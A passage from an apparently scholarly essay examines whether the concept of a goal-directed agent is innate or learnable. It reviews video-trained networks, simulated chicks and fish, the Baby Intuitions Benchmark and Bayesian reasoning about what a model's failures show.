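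Ruling out human text as the source of a model's agent concept would require training the model only on text that no person composed. A program could move letters around a grid and print only the position of everything at each step. Some letters would seek out particular objects by the shortest open route, and others would drift or bounce off walls. After training on this record, the model would see a new letter visit the same object eight times, and would then have to continue the record after the object had moved. It should also have to predict the letter's route after a wall was removed.

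Andreas's encyclopedia is an early step towards this because its text contained no words for authors or beliefs. However, nothing in it pursued a goal. Treger and Ullman came closer by replacing the words in their version of the swapped-objects test with strings of 0s and 1s, but they trained their networks on hundreds of examples of the test itself, so the networks did not have to discover that tracking goals helps with prediction. In the grid experiment, the swapped objects should appear only after training. The programmer would still decide that some letters have goals, but would not tell the model which ones, or that letters differ in this way.

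## Models that learn about agents without text

A network that learns from video, or by moving around a simulated world, never reads a sentence about what anybody wants. If it came to expect agents to pursue goals, it could not have got the idea from human writing. Suppose someone starts at 50 per cent on whether the concept is natural. They give such a network a 60 per cent chance of finding the concept if it is natural, and 10 per cent if it is a human peculiarity. Success would raise their confidence to

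0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86 per cent,

whereas the similar sum for a language model gave 51.

People still influence what these networks learn from, though to different degrees.

| Source of experience | What people still decide |
|---|---|
| Internet video | What to film, how to frame it and when to cut |
| Video from infants' head cameras | What adults do in front of the child, and where the child looks |
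| A simulated animal's surroundings | The surroundings, the animal's body and what counts as a reward |
| Other agents in a simulation | The rules of the world and the rewards |

The best source of data depends on the question. Head-camera video is the most relevant for finding out whether a baby could learn the concept, because it resembles a baby's own data, even though it is full of people. Finding out whether the concept is natural requires learners with as little human influence as possible, so agents trained only among other agents would be better. If a network trained among simulated foragers learned about goals, that would be little evidence of what a 6-month-old can pick up at home.

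### Learning from internet video

V-JEPA, the best-known network that learns about the world by watching, trains by guessing how its encoder would describe the hidden parts of a video. A second copy of the encoder, which sees the whole video, supplies the answer. If both copies trained freely, they could bring the error down to zero by describing every video in the same way. So the second copy only follows the first slowly. In the version that Xu and Cai (2026) trained for *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, the connection strengths at the start of training changed at each step by the rule

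second copy ← 0.998 × second copy + 0.002 × encoder.

Because V-JEPA predicts descriptions, it can ignore details it cannot predict, such as how every leaf on a tree will flutter, which a network that predicts pixels has to guess. This seems to help it learn about objects. Garrido and colleagues gave the same tests to a network that predicts pixels and to two large models that answer in text, and all three did little better than untrained networks. V-JEPA scored well after training on 1,289 hours of video, and above chance after 128 hours, about a week's worth. But it did not reliably beat untrained networks on solidity, collisions or whether things keep their colour.

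Being able to leave out details could help or hinder the encoder in learning about agents. What a person wants partly predicts where they will walk next, so encoding goals can improve predictions. But if goals are hard to infer, the encoder may discard the details of people's movements, as it does with the fluttering leaves.

The 128 hours also came from online tutorials. People who film tutorials usually point the camera at their work and cut the parts where nothing happens, so a week of tutorials probably contains many more clear views of purposeful action than a week of ordinary life.

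V-JEPA's success with objects did not extend to harder tests. On IntPhys 2, a newer set of clips with moving cameras and realistic shadows, the version trained on 128 hours was right 54 per cent of the time, according to *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. V-JEPA 2, a later model trained on more than a million hours, scored 52 per cent, while people scored 96 per cent.

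Prediction error also may not measure surprise at all. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed V-JEPA 2 a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Above a solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
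| Above a gap | Impossible | Possible |

Across 256 versions of the scene, the average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform. Testing only the gap would have suggested that the network understands support, and testing only the platform would have suggested that it doesn't. The stop itself seems to have been hard to predict. In other clips, replacing the video with a single frozen frame often raised the error, and tinting the whole clip lowered it.

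V-JEPA 2 may still encode slightly more about which events are possible than its prediction errors show. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations of the IntPhys 2 clips, and it told possible events from impossible ones 58 per cent of the time.

Tests of what models learn about agents need the same crossed design. Liu and Spelke used one with babies, comparing high and low jumps both when a barrier was in the way and when it stood beyond the goal. If a network predicted high jumps less accurately than low ones in both cases, testing it only with the barrier in the way would make it appear to expect efficient movement.

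### Learning from a child's point of view

Head cameras on babies and toddlers record footage much closer to what a child sees. The December 2025 opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of such footage from three children aged 6 to 32 months. The model scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing.

This result is only weak evidence that children's experience is too poor to learn from, since a million hours of other video hardly helped either. The recordings also amount to only about 47 days of waking life, spread over three children. The paper suggests that networks may need to act as well as watch, because children can connect what they see with how they just moved.

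Xu and Cai trained another V-JEPA model on a larger collection, 868 hours of video from children aged 6 to 36 months, and looked at where in the picture its error rose. If a ball vanishes, the error should rise where the ball ought to be. They compared this local error with the average error over the whole picture for 150 pairs of clips, using a copy of the model saved early in training.

| | Local error higher for the impossible clip | Local error not higher |
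|---|---|---|
| **Whole-picture error higher for the impossible clip** | 47 pairs | 19 pairs |
| **Whole-picture error not higher** | 24 pairs | 60 pairs |

The two measures disagreed on 28.7 per cent of the pairs. In the 19 pairs in the top right cell, the model passed the usual test because of errors elsewhere in the picture. By the end of training the measures agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs, but they had agreed about as often before training. Accuracy on these clips was still near 50 per cent. The model had processed about a hundredth as many clips as one of the large V-JEPA models it was compared with, so longer training might have helped.

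A different design did much better with the same kind of data. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on pairs of frames less than half a second apart. The network was given all of the first frame and a random 10 per cent of the second, and had to fill in the rest. Because it had so little of the second frame, it had to take the appearance of things from the first and use the visible patches to work out what had moved.

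Aw and colleagues then tested the network by changing its input. To find the edges of a cup, they shifted one small patch of the cup in the second frame and recorded which other parts of the picture the network moved with it. Those parts belonged to the cup. A network trained on the 868 hours separated objects about as well as several systems trained on pictures labelled by people. One trained on 132 hours from a single child did nearly as well on most tasks.

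They also tested the network on short clips in which a hand moved one or two objects. It was right nearly every time on most kinds of event, such as one object pushing another or a stack moving together. V-JEPA 2 did as well after training on internet video, but not after training on the children's video. So a network's failure to learn from a child's experience may be due to its design. The first network predicts pixels, so predicting pixels can work on some tests. But the clips did not test whether the network had learned that hidden objects persist, as V-JEPA had, which requires a longer memory.

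One finding that seems to bear on agents is that several of the network's attention heads followed the hand, which Aw and colleagues call the "causal agent", when the network predicted how an object would move. But they had already shown the network where the hand would end up, so it only had to predict the object's movement, whereas the observer in Woodward's test has to predict the hand's. A network can learn that hands move objects without learning that reaching is directed at a goal, just as it could learn that a falling branch moves whatever it hits.

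All these studies test knowledge of objects, and none tests whether the network expects agents to have goals or act efficiently.

If a network did learn about goals from head-camera video, a nativist could still argue that it benefited from an innate bias in the child wearing the camera. If newborns' preference for things that seem to move by themselves is innate and lasts, the video will show people more often, and more centrally, than video from a camera pointed at random. Researchers could test this explanation by training a second network on video from a camera fixed to a shelf in the same rooms. If only the network trained on the child's video learned about goals, where the child looked would probably be part of the reason.

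Aw and colleagues distinguish innate machinery for learning, such as what a network tries to predict, from innate content, such as the concept of an object. Their network starts with a lot of machinery but no concept of an object. If a similar network learned about goals, that would be evidence that innate content about agents isn't needed, but not that the right machinery isn't needed.

### From objects to goals

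Researchers have devised tests of whether machines understand that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently. Besides the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) produced AGENT, a large set of computer-generated 3D animations based on infant studies. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda, Dillon and colleagues, 2024) added scenes about belief and social ties, and introduced a network that learns without labels. According to Treger and Ullman, that work found that current networks have a limited ability to attribute goals.

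Other studies come closer to testing whether models recognise goals, but they use human language or labels. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that the model of that name can be adapted to predict people's next actions. The adaptation needs examples in which people have named the actions, so good performance does not show that the model learned on its own to group behaviour by goal.

In *SVBench*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven systems that generate video from a written prompt. Some of the scenes were about goals, such as reaching around an obstacle or choosing the right tool. The prompts described only visible behaviour, leaving out phrases such as "decides to help". A model that handles both images and text judged the videos. They found that the videos looked realistic but often made little social sense. Because the systems had learned from captions as well as video, even a good score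 would have been poor evidence that a model can learn about agents from video alone.

Treger and Ullman ran a simpler experiment on preferences. Each actor appeared ten times, each time choosing the same object over a different alternative, and a network had to predict the actor's choice when the alternatives were new. It was right about 82 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained it on new actors with new favourites, it began at chance but learned faster than it had the first time. It seems to have learned something general, perhaps that each actor sticks to one object. However, the researchers gave it scenes already divided into one actor and two objects. A network that learns from raw video would have to make that division itself.

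A recent test of physical prediction could be adapted to agents. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave video generators pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite futures, such as a box just short of tipping off a table and the same box a few millimetres further out. A model passed a pair only if it got both futures right, which guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. The best of 11 models passed 18.3 per cent of the pairs. When the prompt stated what would happen, the same model passed 73.7 per cent, so it had more difficulty predicting the future than drawing it.

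A version for agents could show a dog on one side of a fence and its food on the other. In the first picture, the gap in the fence is just wide enough for the dog, and in the second it is slightly too narrow. A model that expected the dog to take the shortest available route would predict a straight path in the first picture and a detour in the second. Researchers would need a model trained without captions to keep language out.

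### Raising digital twins

When a network is trained on video, there is always some doubt about whether its experience matches an animal's. In a digital twin experiment, researchers raise an artificial learner in a simulated copy of a real animal's surroundings, then give the learner and the animal the same test. The psychologist Justin Wood and his colleagues at Indiana University have done this with chicks and fish.

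*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared chicks with artificial learners. Each chick hatched in the dark and spent its first week in a chamber with one object, which rocked back and forth on a screen. The researchers built the same chamber in a video game engine and put 312 simulated learners into it, each with a camera and a small neural network. The learners' only reward was an internal one, called "curiosity", for seeing something new or hard to predict.

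All the chicks came to prefer their object to a blank screen, and spent an average of 88 per cent of their time beside it. Only 37 per cent of the artificial learners developed this preference. In a harder test, the chicks and artificial learners had to tell their object from another one while seeing it from new angles, so both objects might look unfamiliar. Eighty-seven per cent of the chicks passed, but only 5 per cent of the artificial learners did. Another 21 per cent of the artificial learners preferred the wrong object, because it looked more like what they were used to.

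Vision transformers, a type of network with few built-in assumptions about space, did better on this task. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, recorded 80,000 pictures from a simulated chick's point of view, a little over two hours' worth. They trained the transformers to form similar internal representations of pictures taken within 300 milliseconds of one another. All but the smallest transformer clearly matched or beat the chicks at recognising the object from new angles.

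But the comparison favoured the transformers. To get an answer from them, the researchers trained a classifier on labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, then tested it on the twelfth. The chicks had seen only one object, from one range of angles, without labels. The experiment shows that a general-purpose network can form a useful description from a chick's experience, but not that it would act on that description as a chick does.

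In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, real and artificial chicks saw an object against one background during rearing and against new backgrounds in the test. Every real chick still recognised the object, but none of the artificial chicks did with any of the several networks the researchers tried.

The experiment most relevant to the concept of an agent used artificial fish. Real zebrafish raised with companions of one colouring later prefer fish of that colouring, whatever colouring they have themselves. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) raised four orange and four blue artificial fish in separate tanks, again with curiosity as the only reward. They then stopped all learning and placed each fish between an orange group and a blue group.

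The artificial fish spent an average of 85.9 per cent of their time near the familiar colour. Five of them spent more than 90 per cent there, while the other three had only weak preferences, of 55 to 63 per cent. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because the average could not have been much above 85 per cent even if the five had never left the familiar group. But the overall preference is clear, and the fish separated by colour when the researchers put all eight in one tank.

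McGraw and colleagues attribute this to curiosity, which drew each fish towards its companions because they were the hardest things to predict in a plain white tank. The fish kept the habit of approaching each other after learning stopped. If curiosity had remained active, they would probably have gone on looking for something new.

A fish could do all this without a concept of an agent. The rule "swim towards orange" would be enough, and following it requires no prediction about where an orange fish will go next or what it will do when something blocks its way. In the test, both groups stayed in place and made identical swimming movements, so only colour could guide the choice. To check whether it mattered that the companions were fish, researchers could raise some artificial fish among orange leaves moved by an unpredictable current. If those fish came to prefer orange as strongly, the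 preference would not be specific to agents.

The fish do show how a general bias can lead a learner towards agents. Lemaire and colleagues found that newly hatched chicks also prefer displays in which the timing of movement is hard to predict. If other animals are often the least predictable things around, an animal attracted to unpredictability will get plenty of experience of them, whether or not it has innate knowledge of agents.

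### Wood's radical empiricism

In the abstract of a talk, *Radical Empiricism* (Indiana University), Justin Wood concludes from these experiments that there is "no need to postulate mysterious core primitives" for objects, numbers or agents. His reason is that general-purpose networks develop many core skills by fitting themselves to experience. He calls the mind's development a "mini-evolution". He thinks a brain starts without knowledge and fits itself to its experience before and after birth, much as species came to fit the world through variation and selection, without a designer.

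This goes further than Buckner's moderate empiricism, which allows for innate faculties such as memory. Wood discussed his work on the podcast Brain Inspired, which attributes a milder view to him, that a position embracing "both nature and nurture" should replace the two sides.

For agents, the weakest part of the argument is the list of skills it rests on. The abstract mentions recognising objects, binding colours to shapes, imprinting, moving in groups and preferring familiar companions. None of these requires the learner to expect anyone to have a goal, so Spelke could still be right about agents even if general-purpose networks acquired all of them just as animals do.

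The networks also don't yet learn as animals do. The chicks all developed much the same preference, while artificial learners that shared one design developed very different preferences in the same chamber. If development consisted only of fitting a general-purpose network to experience, we might expect real chicks to vary too. A nativist can explain their uniformity by proposing that something unlearned steers every chick towards the same result. An empiricist can reply that the artificial learners are crude and that better ones would vary less, a reasonable prediction that still has to be tested.

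Wood and colleagues found some of the strongest contrary evidence themselves, when chicks raised in an unnatural world still expected hidden objects to stay put. A brain that only fitted itself to what it saw should have learned that world's rule. Wood can answer that the chicks had already learned about objects before hatching, from retinal waves. His theory includes experience before birth for this reason, but that makes it harder to test, because almost any early ability might come from experience that nobody has recorded.

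The comparison between learning and evolution can also be used to argue for innate knowledge. If evolution fitted beaks and wings to the world, it could have fitted brains too, and a chick might hatch with knowledge that helped its ancestors survive. So even if learning is like a small-scale evolution within each animal's life, that does not make innate knowledge unlikely.

Finally, the artificial animals start with more than a general-purpose network. The researchers chose the curiosity reward, the shape of the body and when learning stops. Samantha Wood (2026), who runs digital twin experiments, describes animals' abilities as coming from general-purpose networks joined to "structured, domain-optimized bodies". Such a body is innate. If a chick's eyes and legs make it likely to follow its mother, what it was born with partly explains what it learns about her, even if its brain had no knowledge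 of her at birth.

### Agents that learn among other agents

Artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning among other agents are given no human-made videos or descriptions of those agents. Such a learner would count as finding the concept of an agent only if it represented the other agents' goals and its design had not supplied that concept.

A learner can earn more reward by learning other agents' goals. Suppose a learner and a faster rival each reach for a red or a blue berry, and the rival gets the berry if both choose the same one. The rival chooses red 90 per cent of the time. A learner that picks at random gets a berry half the time, while one that knows the rival's preference picks blue and gets a berry 90 per cent of the time.

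Whether the learner needs the idea of a goal to predict the rival's moves depends on the layout of the world. If the red berry is always on the left, "the rival goes left" works just as well as "the rival wants red". If the berries change places, only the second rule works. A programmer who shuffles the berries therefore makes it useful for the learner to represent goals, without building in the knowledge that goals exist or which things have them.

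*Machine Theory of Mind* builds in more, since its network, ToMnet, received episodes already sorted by agent. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) builds in still more. It trains a network to infer a simulated agent's desires, beliefs and goal from its path. The simulator provides the correct answers for all three during training, and the network has a separate channel for each. The study also assumes that agents take nearly the shortest path to their goals. If the network succeeds, that shows that a path contains enough information to recover a goal, but not that a learner would look for one without being trained to.

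McGraw and colleagues' fish come closer to a fair test, because they learned by reinforcement among other fish without being told what a companion was. But the study recorded only where the fish swam, which cannot show whether they represented one another's goals. Their curiosity module could help test this. It predicts what a fish will see next, and its prediction error is the same kind of measure that researchers call surprise in V-JEPA. Researchers could show a fish a companion taking a pointless detour and check whether the error rises, while controlling for unfamiliar movement.

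These fish would probably fail a test of whether they can infer another agent's preferences, whatever they had experienced. That inference requires some memory of where the other agent went before, and their module makes its prediction from only the current view and the fish's own action. Adding a general-purpose memory would not supply the category of an agent, since the memory would be just as useful for remembering where the walls are.

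Researchers could look for goals inside a learner by probing and intervening, as they do with language models. They would try to read the rival's preferred berry from the learner's internal activity before the rival moves, then alter that activity and see whether the learner reaches for the other berry. They would need to know which berry the rival prefers, but would never give the learner that label. They could also test the learner with a wall. A learner that expects the rival to go to the red berry may have learned only a fixed habit, but one that also expects the rival to take the shortest way round a new wall has something closer to what 6-month-olds have.

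A learner of this kind may be able to predict its companions by working out what it would do in their place, because they often run the same algorithm and receive the same rewards as it does. A baby watching a cartoon circle does not have this shortcut. The shortcut might be a good way to find the concept of an agent, and it resembles Woodward's idea that babies learn about goals from their own reaching. But a learner that relies on it might be unable to predict anything unlike itself. Researchers could test this by introducing an agent that pursues something the learner has never had any reason to pursue.

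## What a failure to learn would show

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark has been the main test of what networks trained without text predict agents will do. The first networks did badly on the swapped objects, but later results from other networks are a good reason to be careful about concluding that the first ones lacked something babies are born with.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues published the benchmark in 2021, and Stojnić and colleagues later showed its cartoons to babies over video calls. Their main experiment tested 58 babies aged 11 months over 288 sessions, with one task per session. In each session, the baby saw eight opening scenes and then two endings, one of which the designers expected to be surprising.

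| Task | Opening scenes | Ending meant to surprise | Did babies look longer at it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal object | A shape goes to the same one of two objects | After the objects swap places, it goes to the other one | Yes (p = .049) |
| Newcomer | The same, with the objects in varying places | The familiar shape, instead of a new one, goes to the other object | No (p = .071, leaning the other way) |
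| Blocked goal | The same, with the objects in varying places | It goes to the other object although its usual one is within reach | No (p = .891) |
| Efficient shape | A shape goes around obstacles to an object | It takes a roundabout path that the obstacles no longer require | Yes (p = .008) |
| Inefficient shape | A shape takes winding paths with nothing in its way | It takes a roundabout path in new surroundings | No (p = .119) |
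| Tool | A shape uses a key to remove a barrier | It fetches the key when the barrier is not in its way | No (p = .853) |

With six tests, a strict researcher might divide the usual threshold of .05 by six and accept only results with p-values below .0083. The efficiency result would just pass and the goal result would not. But the goal result agrees with the result from the first group of babies and with Woodward's experiments, so it is probably real.

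The other four results are hard to interpret. In the newcomer task, the new shape appeared only in the ending meant to be unsurprising, and babies may have looked at it because it was new. In the blocked-goal task, the obstacles changed between the opening scenes and the endings, so babies may have thought they were looking at a different place. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that babies expect efficiency even from a shape that has been inefficient, because responses to the two kinds of shape did not differ reliably (p = .484). This is weak evidence, since the babies showed no reliable expectation about the inefficient shape itself.

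Stojnić and colleagues gave the same six tasks to three networks modelled on ToMnet. Two predicted the shape's next move, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. Unlike the babies, the networks had been trained on thousands of similar cartoons, from a set of 28,000 with no surprising endings. In some cartoons, the shape started right beside two objects and always chose the same one, wherever the objects were. In others, it went around obstacles to a single object. To pass the goal-object test, a network had to combine what it had learned from both kinds of cartoon.

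None of the three did. On the benchmark's full set of goal-object tests, one of the networks that predicted moves had a larger prediction error when the shape went to the passed-over object only 26 per cent of the time, so it usually predicted that the shape would return to the same place. The other two scored about 48 per cent, close to chance, and tended to predict that the shape would go to the nearer object. Gandhi and colleagues found this puzzling, because the practice cartoons showed shapes consistently going to the same object, not the same place.

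In the benchmark's early results, the same networks that failed on goals were right about efficient paths more than 95 per cent of the time. On the cartoons that the babies saw, the networks expected efficiency more strongly than the babies did. So a network can learn to expect efficient movement, at least from thousands of examples in which every agent is efficient.

Stojnić and colleagues also calculated how much each network's responses differed from the babies' overall. They put surprise and looking time on a common scale and took the root mean square of the differences across the six tasks. The networks' errors were 0.297, 0.319 and 0.492. An observer with no expectations would have had an error of only 0.143.

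This comparison is less damaging to the networks than it sounds, because the babies' preferences were weak and an observer with no preferences is bound to be close to them. An observer with exactly the opposite preferences, equally strong, would have an error of 2 × 0.143 = 0.286, lower than any of the three networks. One that agreed with the babies on every task, but four times as strongly, would have an error of 3 × 0.143 = 0.429. The goal-object test is better evidence of a difference between the babies and the networks.

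### Later networks on the same tests

Hein and Diepold later trained a video transformer on the same practice cartoons as the networks in that comparison, and it passed the goal-object test 82 per cent of the time. It had about 772,000 adjustable connections, fewer than the two earlier networks that predicted moves, which had 926,000 and 986,000. So the earlier networks did not fail because they were too small or because the cartoons contained too little information.

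In *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023) tried a different design, a graph network, which receives each scene as a list of things with their positions, colours, shapes and arrangement. The table shows how often each network gave a higher surprise score to the ending that the benchmark counts as surprising. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

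| Task | Three networks of 2021 | Video transformer | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal object | 26–48% | 82% | 49% |
| Newcomer | 48–50% | 49% | 75% |
| Blocked goal | 74–82% | 90% | 86% |
| Efficient shape | Above 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Inefficient shape | 50–74% | 30% | 86% |
| Tool | 67–80% | 93% | 72% |

In the task with the inefficient shape, the benchmark scores a network as correct if its measured surprise at a roundabout path is greater when the shape used to move efficiently than when it never did. The babies showed no such difference, and they also didn't respond to the newcomer as the benchmark's designers expected, so a higher score on these two tasks does not make a network more like a baby.

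The transformer had some help in finding the agent. To save memory, Hein and Diepold gave it only the three patches of each frame that had changed most since the previous frame. Almost nothing in these cartoons moves except the agent, so this amounts to a built-in bias toward moving things, much like the one newborns have. They also trained the transformer to predict the agent's position, using correct answers that identified which thing on the screen was the agent.

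The graph network had even more help, because its input labelled the agent, but it still scored no better than chance on the goal-object test. That test is about whether agents pursue objects or places, which the label did not specify. The network did better with the newcomer, perhaps because the objects had moved around during the opening scenes, making the shape's preference clear. The 3-month-olds in Woo and colleagues' study also succeeded only when an actor's reaches separated the object from the place. But the graph network may only have learned to treat unfamiliar shapes differently.

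### Models with planning built in

The highest scores come from a model that its designers gave a theory of agents. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* describes this model, which uses inverse planning to estimate which objects each shape prefers and how efficient the shape is, and updates both estimates after every scene. Suppose the model starts by treating a ball and a cube as equally attractive, with that assumption weighted as one imaginary visit to each. After eight real visits, all to the ball, the model's probability that the next visit will be to the ball is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 90 per cent.

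The model scored between about 96 and 99.7 per cent on all six tasks. However, its list of possible goals contained objects but no places, so when the objects swapped places, it could not expect the shape to go back to the old place. It also received the position and identity of everything in the scene, so it did not have to work them out from the video. Its designers tuned its final judgements on artificial examples. Bortoletto and colleagues left it out of their comparison because, they say, those examples were similar to the tests.

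The results were similar on AGENT, the set of 3D animations by Shu and colleagues. A model that combined inverse planning with simulated physics did well there, while networks with few built-in assumptions often failed to generalise as people do. Gandhi and colleagues note that networks trained to predict an agent's moves did better on AGENT than on their own benchmark. They think this is because AGENT's practice and test scenes are more alike. If they are right, how badly a network fails depends partly on how much the test differs from its training.

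A more recent model infers goals from much richer scenes. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, made 500 animations in which two shapes push objects around a room with walls. The shapes may cooperate, compete or get in each other's way. Their model, SIMPLE, guesses what each shape wants, how it feels about the other and how strong it is. It then simulates what would happen if the guess were right and compares the result with the animation:

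P(animation | guess) ∝ exp(−β × total distance between simulated and actual positions),

where β determines how heavily a mismatch counts. The model changes its guess, concentrating on a stretch where the simulation went wrong, and tries again.

People identified the shapes' goals 78 per cent of the time. SIMPLE's accuracy did not differ reliably from theirs in three of the four kinds of scene. In the fourth, where the shapes competed for an object, SIMPLE scored 59 per cent and people scored 76. A graph network trained on a few hundred of the animations got the relationship wrong in every competitive scene, often because it classified a tug-of-war as cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model trained on pictures and text, also matched people's judgements much less closely than SIMPLE did.

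Ying and colleagues also tested a version that assumed the shapes were planning but did not simulate forces and collisions. Even when the two shapes had nothing to do with each other, it identified only 35 per cent of their goals. An innate assumption that agents plan might therefore be of limited use to a baby who did not also know, or learn, how things move when pushed.

These models show that a built-in theory of agents is enough to pass the tests, if the model can also perceive the scene, but not that a learner needs to start with one. The inverse-planning model's score would be the same whether babies are born with its assumptions or acquire them by six months, so it does not favour either view. The video transformer's 82 per cent is some evidence that a learner can succeed without a planner, though the transformer also had help.

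Ying and colleagues hope to train an ordinary network to reproduce SIMPLE's answers, because SIMPLE needs many slow simulations. The network would have no built-in planner, but its success would not show that the concept of an agent can be learned from watching agents, because the network would have learned from a model that already had the concept.

### Why a network might fail

A network may fail a test of what it expects from agents because it lacks an innate assumption that babies have, but there are at least five other possible explanations. To isolate one explanation, researchers should change only one thing.

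| Explanation | Follow-up | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data, or the wrong kind | Train the same network on more or different data | It passes |
| Wrong objective | Have the same network predict something else from the same data | It passes |
| Network too small | Train a larger one on the same data | It passes |
| The test misses what the network learned | Keep the trained network, and examine its internal activity or ask in another way | The knowledge turns up |
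| No innate prior | Give the network only the assumption that agents pursue goals | It passes, after the changes above have not helped |
| The concept is not natural | Train strong learners of very different kinds | They predict agents well in new situations without it |

Researchers should test an innate prior only after trying better data, other objectives and larger networks. Almost any network would improve if researchers gave it part of the answer, so an improvement shows only that the prior is enough. If the other changes have all failed, the improvement begins to suggest that the prior is needed. Researchers should also try a more general prior, such as a preference for short descriptions, in case it works just as well.

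Hein and Diepold's work gives a small example of how the training objective affects what a model learns. Their transformer did better on tasks such as the goal-object test when it had to predict the next frame as well as the agent's position. To predict the frame, it had to keep track of what each shape looked like, which it could otherwise ignore.

Recent tests of models that handle both pictures and text show how easily a test can miss what a model has learned. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models with a puzzle about what someone else can see. Three blocks stand on a table, and a partition hides one of them from a "director" on the far side. The director asks for the largest block. If the hidden block is the largest of the three, the director must mean the larger of the other two.

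Seven of the nine models got this wrong in all 12 scenes. Yet when asked which blocks the director could see, the nine models together were right 71 per cent of the time. When a single prompt asked first what the director could see and then which block to move, three of the seven went from 0 correct answers to 10 or more. These three could work out the director's view but did not use it unless prompted. GPT-5.4 still got every scene wrong, so this does not explain all the failures.

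Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on short silent films of two triangles, which psychologists show to adults. In some films one triangle coaxes, mocks or tricks the other, in some one chases the other, and in some both drift about. The models saw 16 still frames from each film, arranged in a single picture, and described what happened. Other models rated from 0 to 5 how much intention each description attributed to the triangles. For the films of coaxing and trickery, the nine models averaged 2.3, while adults in an earlier study averaged 4.3. The models' scores were much closer to the adults' for the chasing films.

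The way the models saw the films explains part of this. When the frames were numbered, five of the nine models gave the coaxing films the highest scores for intention, the chasing films lower scores and the drifting films the lowest. None did when the frames had no numbers. But numbering the frames hardly raised the average score for the coaxing films (from 2.25 to 2.31), and showing four of the models the frames in reverse order hardly lowered those models' average for the same films (from 2.65 to 2.56). This suggests that the models relied more on how the triangles looked in the pictures than on the order of their movements.

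The models almost certainly have the idea of trickery, since models of this kind answer difficult written questions about what people believe. They probably have trouble recognising it from the pictures. Researchers could check by giving them a written list of the triangles' positions at each moment. If the models then recognised the trickery, the problem would be reading the pictures, and if they didn't, it would be interpreting movement. Part of the gap between the models and the adults may also reflect a difference in scoring, since human raters scored the adults.

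Sorting a model's mistakes by cause can also help explain its failure. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models about things that people see at a glance, such as why someone has stopped running after a bus. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, was right 53.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.1 per cent for people. Most models did worst on questions about people's minds and social roles. But when the researchers sorted 8,573 wrong answers of all kinds, they attributed 53 per cent to misperceiving something visible, 41 per cent to a wrong inference about something unseen and only 5 per cent to faulty reasoning from correct facts. A model that has the relevant concepts will still be unable to explain why the runner stopped if it hasn't noticed the bus driving away.

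Systems that generate video must draw the answer as well as predict it. On SVBench, Peng and colleagues found overall scores from 27.6 to 79.6 per cent. In scenes that required reaching around an obstacle, scores ranged from 17 to 69 per cent. Each score is the average of five yes-or-no judgements, one of which is only whether the video looks plausible. In one example, a man was supposed to follow a woman's gaze to a drawer. The video showed the two of them talking instead, but still got one mark out of five. A system may also score low because it draws hands badly. To separate drawing from prediction, researchers could show a system finished videos of sensible and pointless detours and compare its prediction errors.

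Peng and colleagues left the classic false-belief test out of their main results because the systems usually make clips of only 5 to 10 seconds, which is too short for the test. This was sensible, because a system could have failed just by running out of time.

### How much a failure should count

How much a failure tells us depends on how likely it was under each theory. Take a strong learner that has a baby's data and a good objective, and that researchers have tested carefully. Suppose that if babies learn what they know about agents, this learner has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If babies are born knowing it, the chance is 40 per cent. It is not higher because a capable learner can often acquire what evolution has given to babies. A failure is then four times as likely under nativism, and someone who began at 50 per cent should move to

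0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80 per cent.

Now take a weak learner, such as a small network with an unsuitable objective. It would probably fail under either theory, say with a probability of 80 per cent if babies learn and 90 per cent if they don't. After its failure, the same person should move only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent.

A success by each learner has the following effect.

| Learner | Confidence in nativism after a failure | After a success |
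|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 40% |
| Weak | 53% | 33% |

With these figures, a weak learner's success is more informative than a strong learner's, because it is more surprising. The best learner for testing nativism therefore depends on what one hopes to show. An empiricist would like to see a learner with few advantages succeed. A nativist would like to see one fail that had every advantage except the disputed one:

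the infant's advantages, apart from innate knowledge of agents ⊆ the model's advantages.

This reverses Warstadt and Bowman's condition, under which a success counts only if the infant has every advantage the model has. The networks of 2021 had no body and nobody to play with, and had seen only cartoons of shapes. A baby has many advantages over them besides any innate knowledge, so their failure is close to the weak case. The same is true of the artificial chicks that failed to recognise their objects.

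Weak failures could add up, but only if they are independent. Each independent failure multiplies the odds in favour of nativism by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so about 12 would have the same effect as one strong failure. The three networks of 2021 shared their practice cartoons and much of their design, so their failures count for little more than one. Hein and Diepold then showed that a different design could pass the goal-object test after training on the same cartoons, which removes most of the remaining support for nativism.

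### Failure and naturalness

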